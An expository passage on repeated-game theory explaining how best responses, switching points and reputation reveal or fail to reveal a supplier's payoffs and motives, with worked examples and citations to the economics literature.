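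These results don't carry over to the buyer's ledger, because they cover only players who never respond to earlier rounds and have no discount factor. Barbara and colleagues suggest future research on changing strategies. If the buyer applied their method for exact equilibria to a hundred honest deals, it would exclude the selfish supplier with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, even if that was the real supplier. A longer ledger wouldn't correct this error. To keep this supplier in the set, the buyer would have to allow for players who pass up a gain of 2 in every round, two fifths of the difference between the supplier's best and worst payoffs.

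## When responses to every strategy reveal the payoffs

The records discussed so far show how the supplier treated the buyers it met. An observer would know far more if it had the supplier's best-response correspondence, which lists all its best replies to each buyer strategy. Even this list leaves the payoffs largely undetermined in a one-round game, but it can determine them almost completely in a long enough repeated game.

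### Why one round leaves payoffs open

Take the selfish supplier and add 10 to its payoff whenever the buyer withholds payment, perhaps because it has generous insurance against unpaid bills.

| | Buyer pays | Buyer withholds payment |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier ships sound goods | 3 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Supplier ships poor goods | 5 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

The insured supplier would much rather not be paid, but in a single round it behaves exactly like the original supplier. Either supplier gains 2 by shipping poor goods if the buyer pays and 1 if the buyer doesn't, and neither can influence whether the buyer pays. The extra 10 therefore cancels out of every comparison the insured supplier makes.

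Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, call two games best-response equivalent if each player has the same best responses in both, whatever it believes the others will do. This holds whenever each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of its payoffs in the other, plus an amount that depends only on the others' actions. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, calls such changes positive affine transformations. The term here covers more than the changes of scale and origin described earlier, because the added amount can vary with the others' actions.

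The supplier has four payoffs. Choosing a scale and an origin fixes two of them, leaving an observer two to find. The selfish supplier's one-round best responses reveal neither, because the supplier ships poor goods whatever it believes, which implies only that T > R and P > S.

An altruistic supplier with w = 0.5 reveals one of the two numbers. If the buyer pays, the supplier gets 4.5 from shipping sound goods and 5 from shipping poor ones. If the buyer withholds payment, the supplier gets 2.5 from sound goods and 1.5 from poor ones. So it ships poor goods when it thinks the chance of payment is above two thirds, and sound goods when it thinks the chance is lower. An observer can work out from this switching point that the supplier gains twice as much from being honest with a non-paying buyer as from cheating a paying one, but can't tell how much the supplier values being paid.

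With three or more actions, best responses can conceal more. Morris and Ui give an example in which x and y are any positive numbers:

| Player's choice | Opponent's first action | Opponent's second action | Opponent's third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | −x | −2x |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2y | −y | y |

A is a bet on the opponent's first action, C is a bet on its third, and B declines both. Whether A is better than B depends on the odds but not on the stake x, because x multiplies every payoff from A. The same is true of C and its stake y. No belief about the opponent makes both bets worth taking, so the player never has to weigh x against y. Its best responses are therefore the same whether x is 1 and y is 10 or x is 10 and y is 1.

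An observer could learn which stake is larger from how the player ranks the two bets when it wants neither. If the opponent is equally likely to take its first or third action, A loses x/2 on average and C loses y/2, so the player chooses B. But a list of best responses shows only that choice, not how the player ranks A and C. Morris and Ui find the same kind of gap in games with diminishing marginal returns, such as when a firm gains less from each further increase in output.

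Seeing all the one-round equilibria would not reveal more about the payoffs either, because two games with the same best responses have the same Nash equilibria. Tewolde studies rules that change each payoff separately, and proves that any such rule that preserves the Nash equilibria of all games also preserves their best responses.

### What repetition adds

Under Lee and Stewart's theorem, repetition removes this ambiguity and leaves only the scale and origin of the payoffs open. The theorem requires enough rounds, enough patience, players who see each other's actions, and a further condition. The abstract of their paper describes this condition only as "weak" and does not connect it with full dimensionality. The calculations below use the supplier's game to illustrate how such a result is possible, but they are not Lee and Stewart's proof.

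In a repeated game, the supplier's action today can change what the buyer does tomorrow, so an amount that depends only on the buyer's action no longer cancels out. The supplier can earn or lose that amount through its own actions.

Suppose there are two rounds and δ is 0.9. The buyer pays in the first round, and pays in the second only if the first shipment was sound. Both the original supplier and the insured one ship poor goods in the second round, since nothing follows it. If the original supplier is honest in the first round, it gets 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5. If it cheats, it gets 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9, so it is honest. The insured supplier also gets 7.5 if it is honest, but it gets 5 + 0.9 × 11 = 14.9 if it cheats, so it cheats.

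Repetition also reveals the stakes in Morris and Ui's example. Suppose the opponent takes its second action in round one. In round two, it takes its third action if the player chose A in round one, and its second action again otherwise. If the player chooses A, it loses x now but can win y in round two by choosing C. With x = 1 and y = 10, this is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the player chooses A. With x = 10 and y = 1, it is worth −9.1, so the player chooses B.

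### Reading payoffs from switching points

We can measure the supplier's payoffs by varying how reliably the buyer rewards honesty. Suppose again that there are two rounds and the buyer pays in the first. If the first shipment was sound, the buyer pays in the second round with probability p, which the supplier knows. Otherwise, it withholds payment.

A supplier that ships poor goods in the last round gets R + δ(pT + (1 − p)P) if it is honest in the first round and T + δP if it cheats. It is therefore honest if δp(T − P) is at least T − R, and it switches from cheating to honesty at

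p = (T − R)/(δ(T − P)) = 2/(0.9 × 4) = 0.556.

Now suppose the buyer opens by withholding payment but otherwise follows the same rule. Honesty in the first round costs the supplier P − S instead of T − R, so the switching point is

p = (P − S)/(δ(T − P)) = 1/(0.9 × 4) = 0.278.

These two numbers don't separate the supplier's payoffs from its patience. A supplier with δ = 0.6 and payoffs of 5, 3.67, 1 and 0.33 would switch at the same two points. It gains less by cheating, but it also gives less weight to the reward.

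A third round distinguishes a supplier with δ = 0.9 from one with δ = 0.6. Suppose the buyer pays in round one, withholds payment in round two whatever happens, and gives the reward in round three. The supplier now discounts the reward twice, so with δ = 0.9 its switching point rises to 0.556/0.9 = 0.617. With δ = 0.6 it would rise to 0.926. Dividing the first switching point by the new one gives δ.

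Once δ is known, the first two switching points give (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5 and (P − S)/(T − P) = 0.25. Setting T = 5 and P = 1 to fix the scale and origin gives R = 3 and S = 0. With that choice, the three switching points determine the whole objective, including the discount factor.

The same tests distinguish between suppliers with identical clean records. Each supplier below has δ = 0.9. Against a grim-trigger buyer, each could play grim trigger itself and complete a hundred honest deals.

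| Supplier | Switching point if the buyer opens by paying | If the buyer opens by withholding payment | If the buyer opens by paying and delays the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.617 |
| Altruistic, w = 0.2 | 0.409 | 0.058 | 0.455 |
| Principled, b = 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.139 | 0.463 |

The altruistic and principled suppliers are hard to tell apart when the buyer starts by paying, but easy to tell apart when it starts by withholding payment. Shipping sound goods to a non-paying buyer lowers the altruistic supplier's payoff by only 0.2, because that supplier values the buyer's gain, but lowers the principled supplier's payoff by 0.5. The selfish supplier would not resemble either of them even if it were more patient, because its first switching point is always twice its second and never falls below 0.5.

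However, these tests reveal the supplier's payoffs but not the reasons for them. The altruistic supplier in the table has payoffs of 5, 3.6, 1.2 and 1. A selfish supplier whose costs and revenues happened to give it the same payoffs would respond identically to every buyer strategy. To attribute these payoffs to altruism, an observer must already know what the supplier earns in each outcome.

With that knowledge, the observer can separate two motives in one supplier. Suppose a supplier gives the buyer's payoff weight w and also gets a bonus b for honesty, but would still ship poor goods in the last round. The difference between its two payoff ratios, (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(T − P), is (1 + w)/(4 − w), which depends only on w. The observer can therefore find w first and then use either ratio to find b.

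### When the buyer cannot influence the supplier

The method fails if the supplier does not care what the buyer does. Suppose the supplier gets 1 for shipping poor goods and 0 for shipping sound ones, whether or not the buyer pays. Then T − P is zero, so the buyer cannot reward the supplier, and no value of p makes it ship sound goods. Its best response to every buyer strategy is to ship poor goods in every round.

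Many other objectives produce the same list of responses. If the supplier got 0.9 instead of 0 for sound goods when the buyer paid, it would still do best by always shipping poor ones. Its discount factor could also be anything between 0 and 1. Best responses can therefore determine payoffs only if some condition excludes such cases.

A supplier that cares about payment but is very impatient creates a similar problem. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, honesty lowers its payoff by at least 1 in the current round. The most it could gain is 4 in every later round, which at δ = 0.1 is worth about 0.44 now, even if the game never ends. It therefore ships poor goods whatever strategy the buyer uses, and would do so even if R were 4.5. This is why a result like Lee and Stewart's needs patient players.

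Constant honesty can be equally uninformative. Consider a supplier that gets 1 for sound goods and 0 for poor ones whatever it is paid, and a principled supplier with b = 2.5. Both are honest whether the buyer rewards honesty or ignores it. To tell them apart, the buyer has to reward cheating. Suppose it pays in round one, then pays in round two with probability p if the first shipment was poor and not at all if it was sound. At δ = 0.9, the principled supplier cheats in round one if p exceeds 0.185, because it loses 0.5 by cheating and values the second payment at 3. The other supplier never cheats. An observer can measure how strongly a supplier prefers honesty only by finding what would make it cheat.

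### Why this does not contradict the folk theorem

According to the folk theorem, a patient supplier with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can be fair, generous or exploitative in equilibrium, depending on what it expects the buyer to do. But its best-response correspondence, which lists its best responses to each possible buyer strategy, is the same in all three cases. Because the list covers every buyer strategy, it depends only on the supplier's objective.

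A hundred honest deals with a grim-trigger buyer show only part of one entry in this list. They give the observer only an inequality: honesty was at least as good for the supplier as cheating. At a switching point, the two are equally good, so the observer gets an equation. But the observer can't find a switching point without seeing the supplier cheat on one side of it, and a clean record contains no cheating.

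Many of the most informative buyer strategies would also never appear in equilibrium. If both sides are selfish and know it, cooperation unravels in the two-round game, so an observer would see only mutual defection and learn nothing about the 0.556 and 0.278 switching points. The best-response correspondence, however, includes the supplier's replies to a buyer who rewards honesty in the last round, even if no such buyer exists.

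The observer also doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the players are playing. Abito and Chen point out that established methods for estimating dynamic games typically assume that players use the same equilibrium in every market. Best-response data don't require this assumption because they describe how one player responds to a given strategy, whether or not that strategy is part of an equilibrium.

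### What could stand in for the full list

Abito and Chen doubt that anyone could observe the list, and its size supports their doubt. Even in a three-round game, the buyer has 128 strategies, counting only those that depend on the supplier's past moves. The best-response correspondence covers all of these and every random mixture of them. In a hundred-round game, each such strategy must specify an action for about 10³⁰ histories.

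According to Abito and Chen's summary of Lee and Stewart's result, the best response to one particular strategy can be enough to reveal the payoffs. This is possible because a single strategy in a long game can contain many tests.

Suppose the buyer divides 198 rounds into 99 pairs and repeats the two-round test in each, starting with p = 0.01 and raising it by 0.01 each time. The buyer ignores what happened in earlier pairs, so the supplier can treat each pair separately. If the selfish supplier with δ = 0.9 knows the buyer's strategy, it cheats in the first round of the first 55 pairs and is honest in the first round of the other 44, so its switching point must lie between 0.55 and 0.56. Here the observer learns a lot from actual conduct alone, because the reward for honesty varies and the supplier sometimes cheats.

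Real buyers rarely run such tests, but a supplier may already deal with buyers who respond differently to its shipments. Suppose some buyers reorder after a sound shipment 50 per cent of the time and others 60 per cent, while none reorders after a poor one. If the supplier cheats the first group and is honest with the second, its switching point lies between 0.5 and 0.6. If the observer knows that δ is 0.9 and sets T = 5 and P = 1, R must be between 2.84 and 3.2.

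Patience is harder to measure this way. Suppose the supplier also has buyers who take one round longer to reorder, and it cheats those who reorder 60 per cent of the time but not those who reorder 70 per cent of the time. Dividing the two ranges implies only that δ is between about 0.71 and 1. With steps of 1 percentage point instead of 10, the range would narrow to between 0.89 and 0.92.

This comparison works only if the supplier knows how often each group reorders and has the same objective towards every group. If the supplier cares more about its regular customers, who are also the most likely to reorder, the observer would mistake that concern for a response to future profit.

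Another option is to ask the supplier what it would do in each situation, as some experimenters do with their participants. Its answers could cover histories that never occur. But if the buyer has never missed a payment, the supplier may not know how it would react to a missed one. And if the buyer will use the answers to decide whether to trade, a selfish supplier has a reason to give the same answers as an honest one.

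## What reputation and long observation reveal about an agent's type

A record of conduct may leave many objectives possible and still make some more probable than others. A buyer who knows the trade might believe that most suppliers are selfish and that a few would be honest at any price. To use such beliefs, the buyer lists the types the supplier might be, where a type is an objective or a fixed way of playing, and gives each a probability. After every delivery, it updates the odds between any two types with Bayes' rule:

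new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance that A would act this way)/(chance that B would act this way).

### Updating on a clean record

Suppose the buyer considers two types equally likely. The intrinsic type ships sound goods because it values honest dealing. The instrumental type ships them because it expects the buyer to punish a bad shipment. If both types are certain to ship sound goods, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 for each delivery, so the odds stay even however many deliveries the buyer sees.

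If the instrumental type slips in 2 per cent of rounds and the intrinsic type never does, the instrumental type has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, chance of completing a hundred clean rounds. After seeing a hundred clean rounds, a buyer who started with a probability of 0.5 that the agent is intrinsic would raise it to 1/(1 + 0.13), or about 0.88. A buyer who started at 0.1 would end at about 0.46.

These figures depend entirely on how often each type slips.

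| Intrinsic type slips | Instrumental type slips | Probability of the intrinsic type after 100 clean rounds, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 0.50 |
| Never | 2% of rounds | 0.88 |
| 1% of rounds | 2% of rounds | 0.73 |
| 2% of rounds | 2% of rounds | 0.50 |
| 2% of rounds | 1% of rounds | 0.27 |

The last row is plausible. A supplier that fears losing the trade may check its shipments more carefully than one that means well, in which case a spotless record is evidence against good intentions. The buyer can't learn the two types' slip rates from one supplier's clean record, so it needs another source for them.

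### Why selfish types imitate

The slips in the table are accidents, but a selfish agent that profits from seeming honest can choose how closely to copy an honest one. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, defines an agent's reputation as what its opponents believe about its type, and illustrates imitation with the chain store game. An established firm faces a series of possible entrants to its market, one per round. If an entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the firm gets, say, 2. If it enters and the firm fights, both get −1. If it enters and the firm accommodates, the entrant gets 1 and the firm gets 0.

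When everyone knows the firm's payoffs and which round is last, every entrant comes in and the firm never fights, much as cooperation unravels. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt about the firm's type changes this. Suppose the firm might be a tough type that always fights. If an ordinary firm never fought, a single fight would convince all later entrants that the firm was tough. Fighting once would then be very profitable, so an ordinary firm would do it too.

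When two entrants remain, we can calculate how often an ordinary firm will imitate a tough one. Suppose both entrants think the firm is tough with probability 0.2. An ordinary firm won't fight the last entrant, so that entrant stays out only if it thinks the probability of a tough firm is at least 0.5. In equilibrium, an ordinary firm fights the earlier entrant with probability 0.25. The probability of a fight is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and after a fight the probability that the firm is tough is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The last entrant is then indifferent between entering and staying out. If it stays out half the time, an ordinary firm's expected gain from having fought is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals its loss from fighting.

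With imitation, a fight raises the probability that the firm is tough from 0.2 to only 0.5, instead of to 1. That increase is just enough to make fighting worthwhile.

Entrants may learn nothing for most of a longer game. If the firm is tough with probability 0.001, about the last ten entrants might come in, however many there are in total. The earlier ones stay out because they expect a fight. While they stay out, the firm never has to show what it would do, and the probability that it is tough remains 0.001.

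Kreps and his co-authors applied the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, both cooperate until the last few rounds. A selfish player cooperates because defecting would reveal that it is not the tit-for-tat type.

An observer who ignores the possibility of imitation can be certain and wrong. *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* (Rasmusen, 2017) gives an example in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 100 in each of 20 rounds. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount, and otherwise each loses 500. There is a tiny chance that a player is stuck with one number throughout. Suppose everyone expects unconstrained players to choose 5, and player 1 chooses 100. By Bayes' rule, player 2 concludes that player 1 must be stuck at 100, and switches to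 100 as well. Player 1 then earns −500 + 19 × 100 = 1,400 over the game instead of 100. An unconstrained player would therefore also choose 100, so player 2 is wrong to assume that only a stuck player would do so. The mistake doesn't harm player 2, because both players prefer to match at 100, but a buyer who mistakes a selfish supplier for a principled one may be harmed.

### How a small doubt can support almost any payoff

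How players behave in these games depends on which unusual type they think an opponent might be. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a general version of this for games with a fixed number of rounds and no discounting. They call a player with the ordinary payoffs "sane" and any other type "crazy".

In their Theorem 3, the crazy type follows a prescribed path until someone departs from it, then plays a one-shot equilibrium from then on. For any feasible payoffs that give each player more than that equilibrium does, and however small the chance of a crazy type, a long enough game has an equilibrium with average payoffs as close to these as we like.

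The supplier's game shows why. Suppose each side thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is a crazy type that plays grim trigger, and N rounds remain. A selfish player that cheats now gets at most 5, followed by 1 in each remaining round, for a total of N + 4. If it cooperates and its partner is crazy, it gets 3N. If its partner is sane, the worst it can get is 0 now and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is therefore worth at least

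0.01 × 3N + 0.99(N − 1) = 1.02N − 0.99.

This exceeds N + 4 once N is at least 250. In a game of 10,000 rounds, two selfish players would cooperate until at most 249 rounds were left. Sane and crazy types act alike until then, so after more than 9,700 rounds of cooperation each side still gives the other a 1 per cent chance of being crazy.

The same method can support exploitation. Suppose buyers suspect that the supplier may be an unusual type that flips a coin each round and ships sound goods on heads and poor goods on tails, for as long as the buyer pays. A buyer who pays this type averages 1.5 a round, only 0.5 more than under mutual defection, so paying is worthwhile only if at least roughly 1,000 rounds remain. In a long enough game, a selfish supplier could be fair or exploitative for almost the whole time, depending on which unlikely type its buyers suspect.

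For two-player games, Theorem 4 extends the result to every feasible and individually rational payoff combination, including those that give a player less than a one-shot equilibrium would. One example is the even division in Aumann's game, which Friedman's method can't support. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a more complicated crazy type here, with three phases. For most of the game, both sides follow the path and use the short mutual punishments of the two-player folk theorem. During a transitional phase, the crazy type finishes any punishment already under way but does not start new ones. In the endgame, it plays a one-shot equilibrium, but if only its opponent misbehaved during the transition, it minmaxes that opponent instead. This threat stops cooperation from unravelling because the crazy type carries it out even though a sane player might not. The last two phases have a fixed length,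 so they hardly affect the average payoff in a long game.

Fudenberg and Maskin conclude that uncertainty about types does not by itself narrow the range of outcomes, but that we can still argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible its crazy type is. Wolitzky responds that sets of types tailored to a particular equilibrium are a special case. If observers allow for many kinds of commitment at once, a much sharper prediction may be possible.

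### A limit on how often observers can be surprised

That prediction concerns a patient agent who meets a series of short-lived partners. The running game is unsuitable for this, because a one-time buyer would always withhold payment, even from a supplier known to be honest. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, use a game in which trust is worthwhile. With labels that fit the supplier, its payoffs are:

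| | Buyer places a premium order | Buyer places a basic order |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier ships sound goods | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Supplier ships poor goods | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The supplier does better in any single round by shipping poor goods. A buyer prefers the premium order if it thinks sound goods are more likely than not. In a one-off deal, the supplier ships poor goods, the buyer places a basic order, and each gets 1. If the supplier could publicly bind itself to sound goods, buyers would place premium orders and the supplier would get 2, which economists call the Stackelberg payoff.

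Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, suppose that buyers see all past actions and assign positive probability, however small, to a committed type that always ships sound goods. They prove that a selfish supplier's payoff in any Nash equilibrium then has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1.

The proof, which Wolitzky sets out in his notes, counts surprises. Let the prior probability of the committed type be 0.01, and suppose the supplier ships sound goods in every round. Before each delivery, the buyer expects sound goods with some probability r. The committed type would ship them for certain, so after a sound delivery Bayes' rule divides the probability of that type by r. Whenever r is below 0.9, the probability of the committed type therefore rises by a factor of more than 1/0.9, or 1.11.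 It starts at 0.01 and can't exceed 1. After 43 increases of 1.11 it would be 0.93, and a 44th would take it above 1. So there can be at most 43 rounds in which buyers give good conduct less than a 0.9 chance. In general, for a prior μ and a threshold q, the limit is

log μ/log q.

Buyers can be wary in at most 43 rounds over the whole game, but those rounds need not come first. A supplier might be trusted for a long time and then face wary buyers for a while.

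A buyer in the table places a premium order if the chance of receiving sound goods is above one half. The same count with q = 0.5 gives at most six rounds without a premium order, because doubling 0.01 seven times would exceed 1. A supplier that always ships sound goods therefore gets at least 0 from six buyers and 2 from each of the others. If the six come first, its average payoff is at least 2δ⁶, or 1.88 at δ = 0.99. Its equilibrium payoff must be at least this high, since it could ship sound goods in every round. A prior of one in a million would raise the limit only to 19 rounds and lower the guaranteed payoff to 1.65.

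In *Reputation*, Manea contrasts this with the folk theorem for the same kind of game when types are known. In that case, a patient supplier's payoff could be barely above its minmax payoff of 1.

The result depends on the supplier expecting many more rounds, as *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) emphasizes. At δ = 0.9, the guarantee is only 1.06, barely more than the supplier gets from shipping poor goods forever. The result also requires buyers to observe the supplier's conduct. If each buyer first decides whether to order, a distrusted supplier may get no orders and so have no chance to prove itself. Levine and Fudenberg adjust their result for games like this, where several of the supplier's strategies can look the same to its buyers.

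The supplier can secure a payoff of nearly 2 by always shipping sound goods, but in some equilibria it does something else that pays as much or more. A high guaranteed payoff therefore doesn't mean that the supplier always behaves well. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Reputation Games* (Li and Pei, 2020) examines the separate question of how often a patient player takes each action.

### Predicting conduct without learning the objective

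The buyers in this argument learn what the supplier will do, but they may never learn that it is the committed type. Suppose a selfish supplier also ships sound goods in every round, because a single poor shipment would lead all future buyers to place basic orders. By cheating, it would gain 1 immediately and lose 1 in each later round, so it stays honest if δ is at least 0.5. Buyers expect sound goods from both types, so they predict every delivery correctly and r is always 1. After a thousand sound deliveries, the probability they assign to the committed type is still 0.01.

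*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) establishes a similar result for players who are all long-lived. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the others' strategies. If these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, Bayesian updating eventually produces accurate forecasts of play. A two-player version requires only a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some positive probability to the other's actual strategy.

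Counting surprises also shows why a grain of truth is enough. Suppose the supplier's actual strategy does not randomize, and the buyer gives it a probability of 0.01. The buyer then gives the supplier's whole sequence of actions a probability of at least 0.01, so its round-by-round predictions can't be badly wrong forever. Having a grain of truth is a substantial requirement, since the supplier's strategy may depend on its own guesses about the buyer and may be one the buyer never considered.

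Even when the grain-of-truth requirement holds, the buyer may learn nothing about the supplier's payoffs. The requirement concerns strategies, and a selfish supplier, a mildly altruistic one and a principled one can all follow grim trigger. The buyer's forecast of sound goods would be equally accurate for all three.

Accurate forecasts also cover only what will happen, not what would happen if the buyer changed its own behaviour. The difference matters to a long-lived buyer but not to a one-time buyer. Wolitzky describes this problem, and the game with premium and basic orders illustrates it. Suppose a long-lived buyer places basic orders and always receives sound goods, but suspects that the supplier would switch to poor goods forever if it ever placed a premium order. The buyer expects 2 a round from staying with basic orders, but 3 once and 1 a round thereafter from switching, so it doesn't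 switch if its δ is above 0.5. It already expects sound goods as long as it places basic orders, so no number of sound deliveries would change its mind.

Some noise can help here, because when the supplier occasionally misreads an order, the buyer sees how it responds to a choice the buyer didn't make. Wolitzky reports that when every signal can follow every action, a much more patient supplier can again secure its Stackelberg payoff, because the buyer gradually learns the supplier's whole strategy.

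If two players are equally patient, reputation may not lead them to a good outcome even when their interests are shared. In a game that Wolitzky takes from work by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas, both players get 1 if each chooses B and 0 otherwise, and each might be a type that always chooses B. When the chance of such types is small and both players are patient, there is an equilibrium in which both average close to 0. If one player needs a lot of convincing before it responds with B, the other has to choose B for a long time without a return, and an equally patient player may not find this worthwhile.

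Sometimes the buyer can trade safely without knowing the supplier's type. *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information* (Hörner and Lovo, 2009) is about equilibria in which each player's strategy is a best reply after every history, whatever it believes about the other's type. In the running prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, a selfish supplier and an altruistic one with w = 0.2 can both play grim trigger. Grim trigger is then the buyer's best reply to both, so it loses nothing by not knowing which supplier it has. Hörner and Lovo point out that in such an equilibrium, a player would not be worse off if it revealed its type. But these equilibria don't always exist. A buyer facing either a selfish supplier that plays grim trigger or a principled one that ships sound goods unconditionally would want to pay the first and withhold payment from the second.

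### Why false reputations fade when actions are hard to see

Suppose now that buyers no longer see exactly what the supplier did, only the condition in which goods arrive. Sound goods arrive undamaged 90 per cent of the time and poor goods 50 per cent. If buyers know that the supplier is selfish, a patient supplier can average at most 1.75 in equilibrium, according to the formula given by Cripps and colleagues. If buyers think the supplier might be committed to sound goods, a sufficiently patient one gets nearly 2 in every equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992. A selfish supplier therefore benefits from doubt about its type, but only temporarily.

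In the main theorem of Cripps and colleagues, which *Econometrica* published in 2004, a long-lived player of fixed type faces a series of short-lived ones. It is either a normal type with known payoffs or a committed type that plays the same action, possibly a random mixture, in every round. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every signal is possible after every combination of actions, so no single bad delivery proves that the supplier cheated.
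- The signals satisfy the individual rank condition, so with enough deliveries buyers can work out any fixed way of acting.
- Buyers have a single best reply to the committed action, and the normal type would not want to take that action against this reply in a single round.

If the supplier is normal, then in any Nash equilibrium buyers' belief that it is the committed type falls to zero in the long run with probability one, so they eventually learn that it was only imitating the committed type.

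The supplier's incentives explain why. Suppose buyers have come to believe that even a normal supplier would ship sound goods with probability 0.99, and that the supplier is the committed type with probability 0.5. A delivery has a 10 per cent chance of arriving damaged if the supplier is committed and a 10.4 per cent chance if it is normal, so one damaged delivery lowers the probability of the committed type only from 0.50 to 0.49. The supplier can therefore ship poor goods today, gain 1, and lose almost no reputation. A normal supplier would do so, and buyers who know this can't keep expecting sound goods from it 99 per cent of the time.

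Cripps and colleagues give an even shorter argument that covers equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the supplier's current reputation. If a normal supplier were certain to ship sound goods in some round, buyers would expect the same from both types and learn nothing from the condition of the delivery. The supplier's reputation would be the same whether or not the goods arrived damaged, so it would have no reason to ship sound ones. It must therefore cheat with some probability in every round, and buyers gradually learn its type from the resulting damage.

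A single lapse may be almost impossible to detect, but repeated lapses change the rate of damage. If a normal supplier ships poor goods in 10 per cent of rounds, 14 per cent of its deliveries arrive damaged instead of 10 per cent. Buyers who start at even odds would need about 570 deliveries, on average, to bring the probability of the committed type down to 1 per cent. After 100 deliveries, that probability would typically have fallen only from 0.5 to about 0.3. If the supplier cheats in only 1 per cent of rounds, buyers would need about 52,000 deliveries to reach 1 per cent. These figures assume a constant rate of cheating, which an equilibrium supplier need not follow, but they show that buyers may need a very long record to learn the supplier's type.

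When buyers see actions exactly, by contrast, a false reputation can last forever. A single poor shipment would prove that the supplier was not committed and could end the premium orders, so a patient selfish supplier never sends one. Noise weakens this deterrent by making each delivery less informative. The selfish supplier then behaves differently from a committed one, and buyers eventually notice the difference despite the noise.

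The third assumption matters too, because if the committed type shipped sound goods exactly half the time, buyers would be indifferent between the two kinds of order, and a normal supplier could keep up the same mixture forever. The theorem also doesn't apply to a supplier that has no reason to lapse because its payoffs make honesty its best choice in every round.

The result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's because the two concern different stretches of the game. Fudenberg and Levine fix the prior and show that a patient enough supplier does well on average, measured from the start. Cripps and colleagues fix the supplier's patience and follow the game until the probability of commitment is too small to guarantee that supplier anything. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) turns to reputations that the informed player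 cannot observe.

Real reputations often seem to last, and Wolitzky discusses two possible reasons. One is that types change. If a firm has a small chance of getting new owners each round, for example, buyers can never be completely sure that it is selfish, so it still has a reason to prove itself. The other is that buyers have short memories. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, buyers see only a limited number of past rounds and trust the supplier more the longer it has gone without exploiting anyone. Once its visible record is completely clean, the supplier exploits them for certain, because trust is then at its highest. It then rebuilds its reputation and exploits them again.

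### When the types act differently

In games where players see each other's actions, a few rounds can contain all the evidence about an agent's type. Pęski models a game between an informed player, who is one of two types, and an uninformed player. A round is a period of revelation if the uninformed player is still unsure of the other's type and the two types would act differently. In a finitely revealing equilibrium, the number of these rounds has a fixed upper limit. The uninformed player learns nothing about the type in any other round.

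Pęski proves that when the players are patient and payoffs satisfy his version of full dimensionality, finitely revealing equilibria can approximate the payoffs of every Nash equilibrium. This result is not obvious, even though beliefs that follow Bayes' rule eventually settle down. After some unlikely histories the players might still have a great deal to reveal, and without discounting, some equilibria have payoffs that no finitely revealing equilibrium can approximate.

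The limit applies to the number of revealing rounds, not their timing. After a thousand uninformative rounds, an observer still can't rule out another revealing round, and may remain uncertain about the agent's type even after the last revealing round. *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (Pęski, 2014) extends the result to more than two types and to games where several players have private information, provided that certain belief-free equilibria exist. In finitely revealing equilibria, the revealing rounds can be far apart, with all types acting alike in between. One of the paper's bargaining examples has efficient equilibria that need arbitrarily many revealing rounds.

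A test round reveals the supplier's type only if neither type wants to imitate the other, which limits how the buyer can use what it learns. Suppose the buyer announces that it will withhold payment for one round as a test. An altruistic supplier with w = 0.6 still prefers to ship sound goods, while a selfish one gets 1 from shipping poor goods and 0 from shipping sound ones. If the buyer then rewards a supplier that passes the test, the selfish one has a reason to pass it too. At δ = 0.9, it will do so if the reward is worth more than about 0.11 in each later round. A one-round test therefore reveals the supplier's type only if the buyer treats the two types almost equally afterwards. With a test of ten unpaid rounds, the reward could be as high as 1.87 a round before a selfish supplier would want to pass.

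## How objectives come apart when the game changes

A buyer loses nothing by not knowing why its supplier is honest while the game stays the same, because selfish, altruistic and principled suppliers will all keep shipping sound goods. But if the trade is about to end, or an unusually large order arrives, what the supplier does depends on its objective. The buyer then has to predict the supplier's behaviour even though all three objectives explain its past behaviour equally well.

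### Two explanations for the same refusals

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* shows how such a prediction can go wrong in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum of money. If the responder accepts, the two players divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money and expects no further rounds should accept any positive offer, but people often refuse low ones.

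The responder may refuse low offers because it dislikes unfair treatment or because it wants a reputation that will bring better ones. The article's model has one parameter for the dislike and another for the expected gain in later rounds, but the responder's decision depends only on their combined size. A responder with a strong dislike and no concern for reputation therefore refuses the same offers as one with no dislike and a strong concern for reputation, so watching more games never changes an observer's odds between the two explanations.

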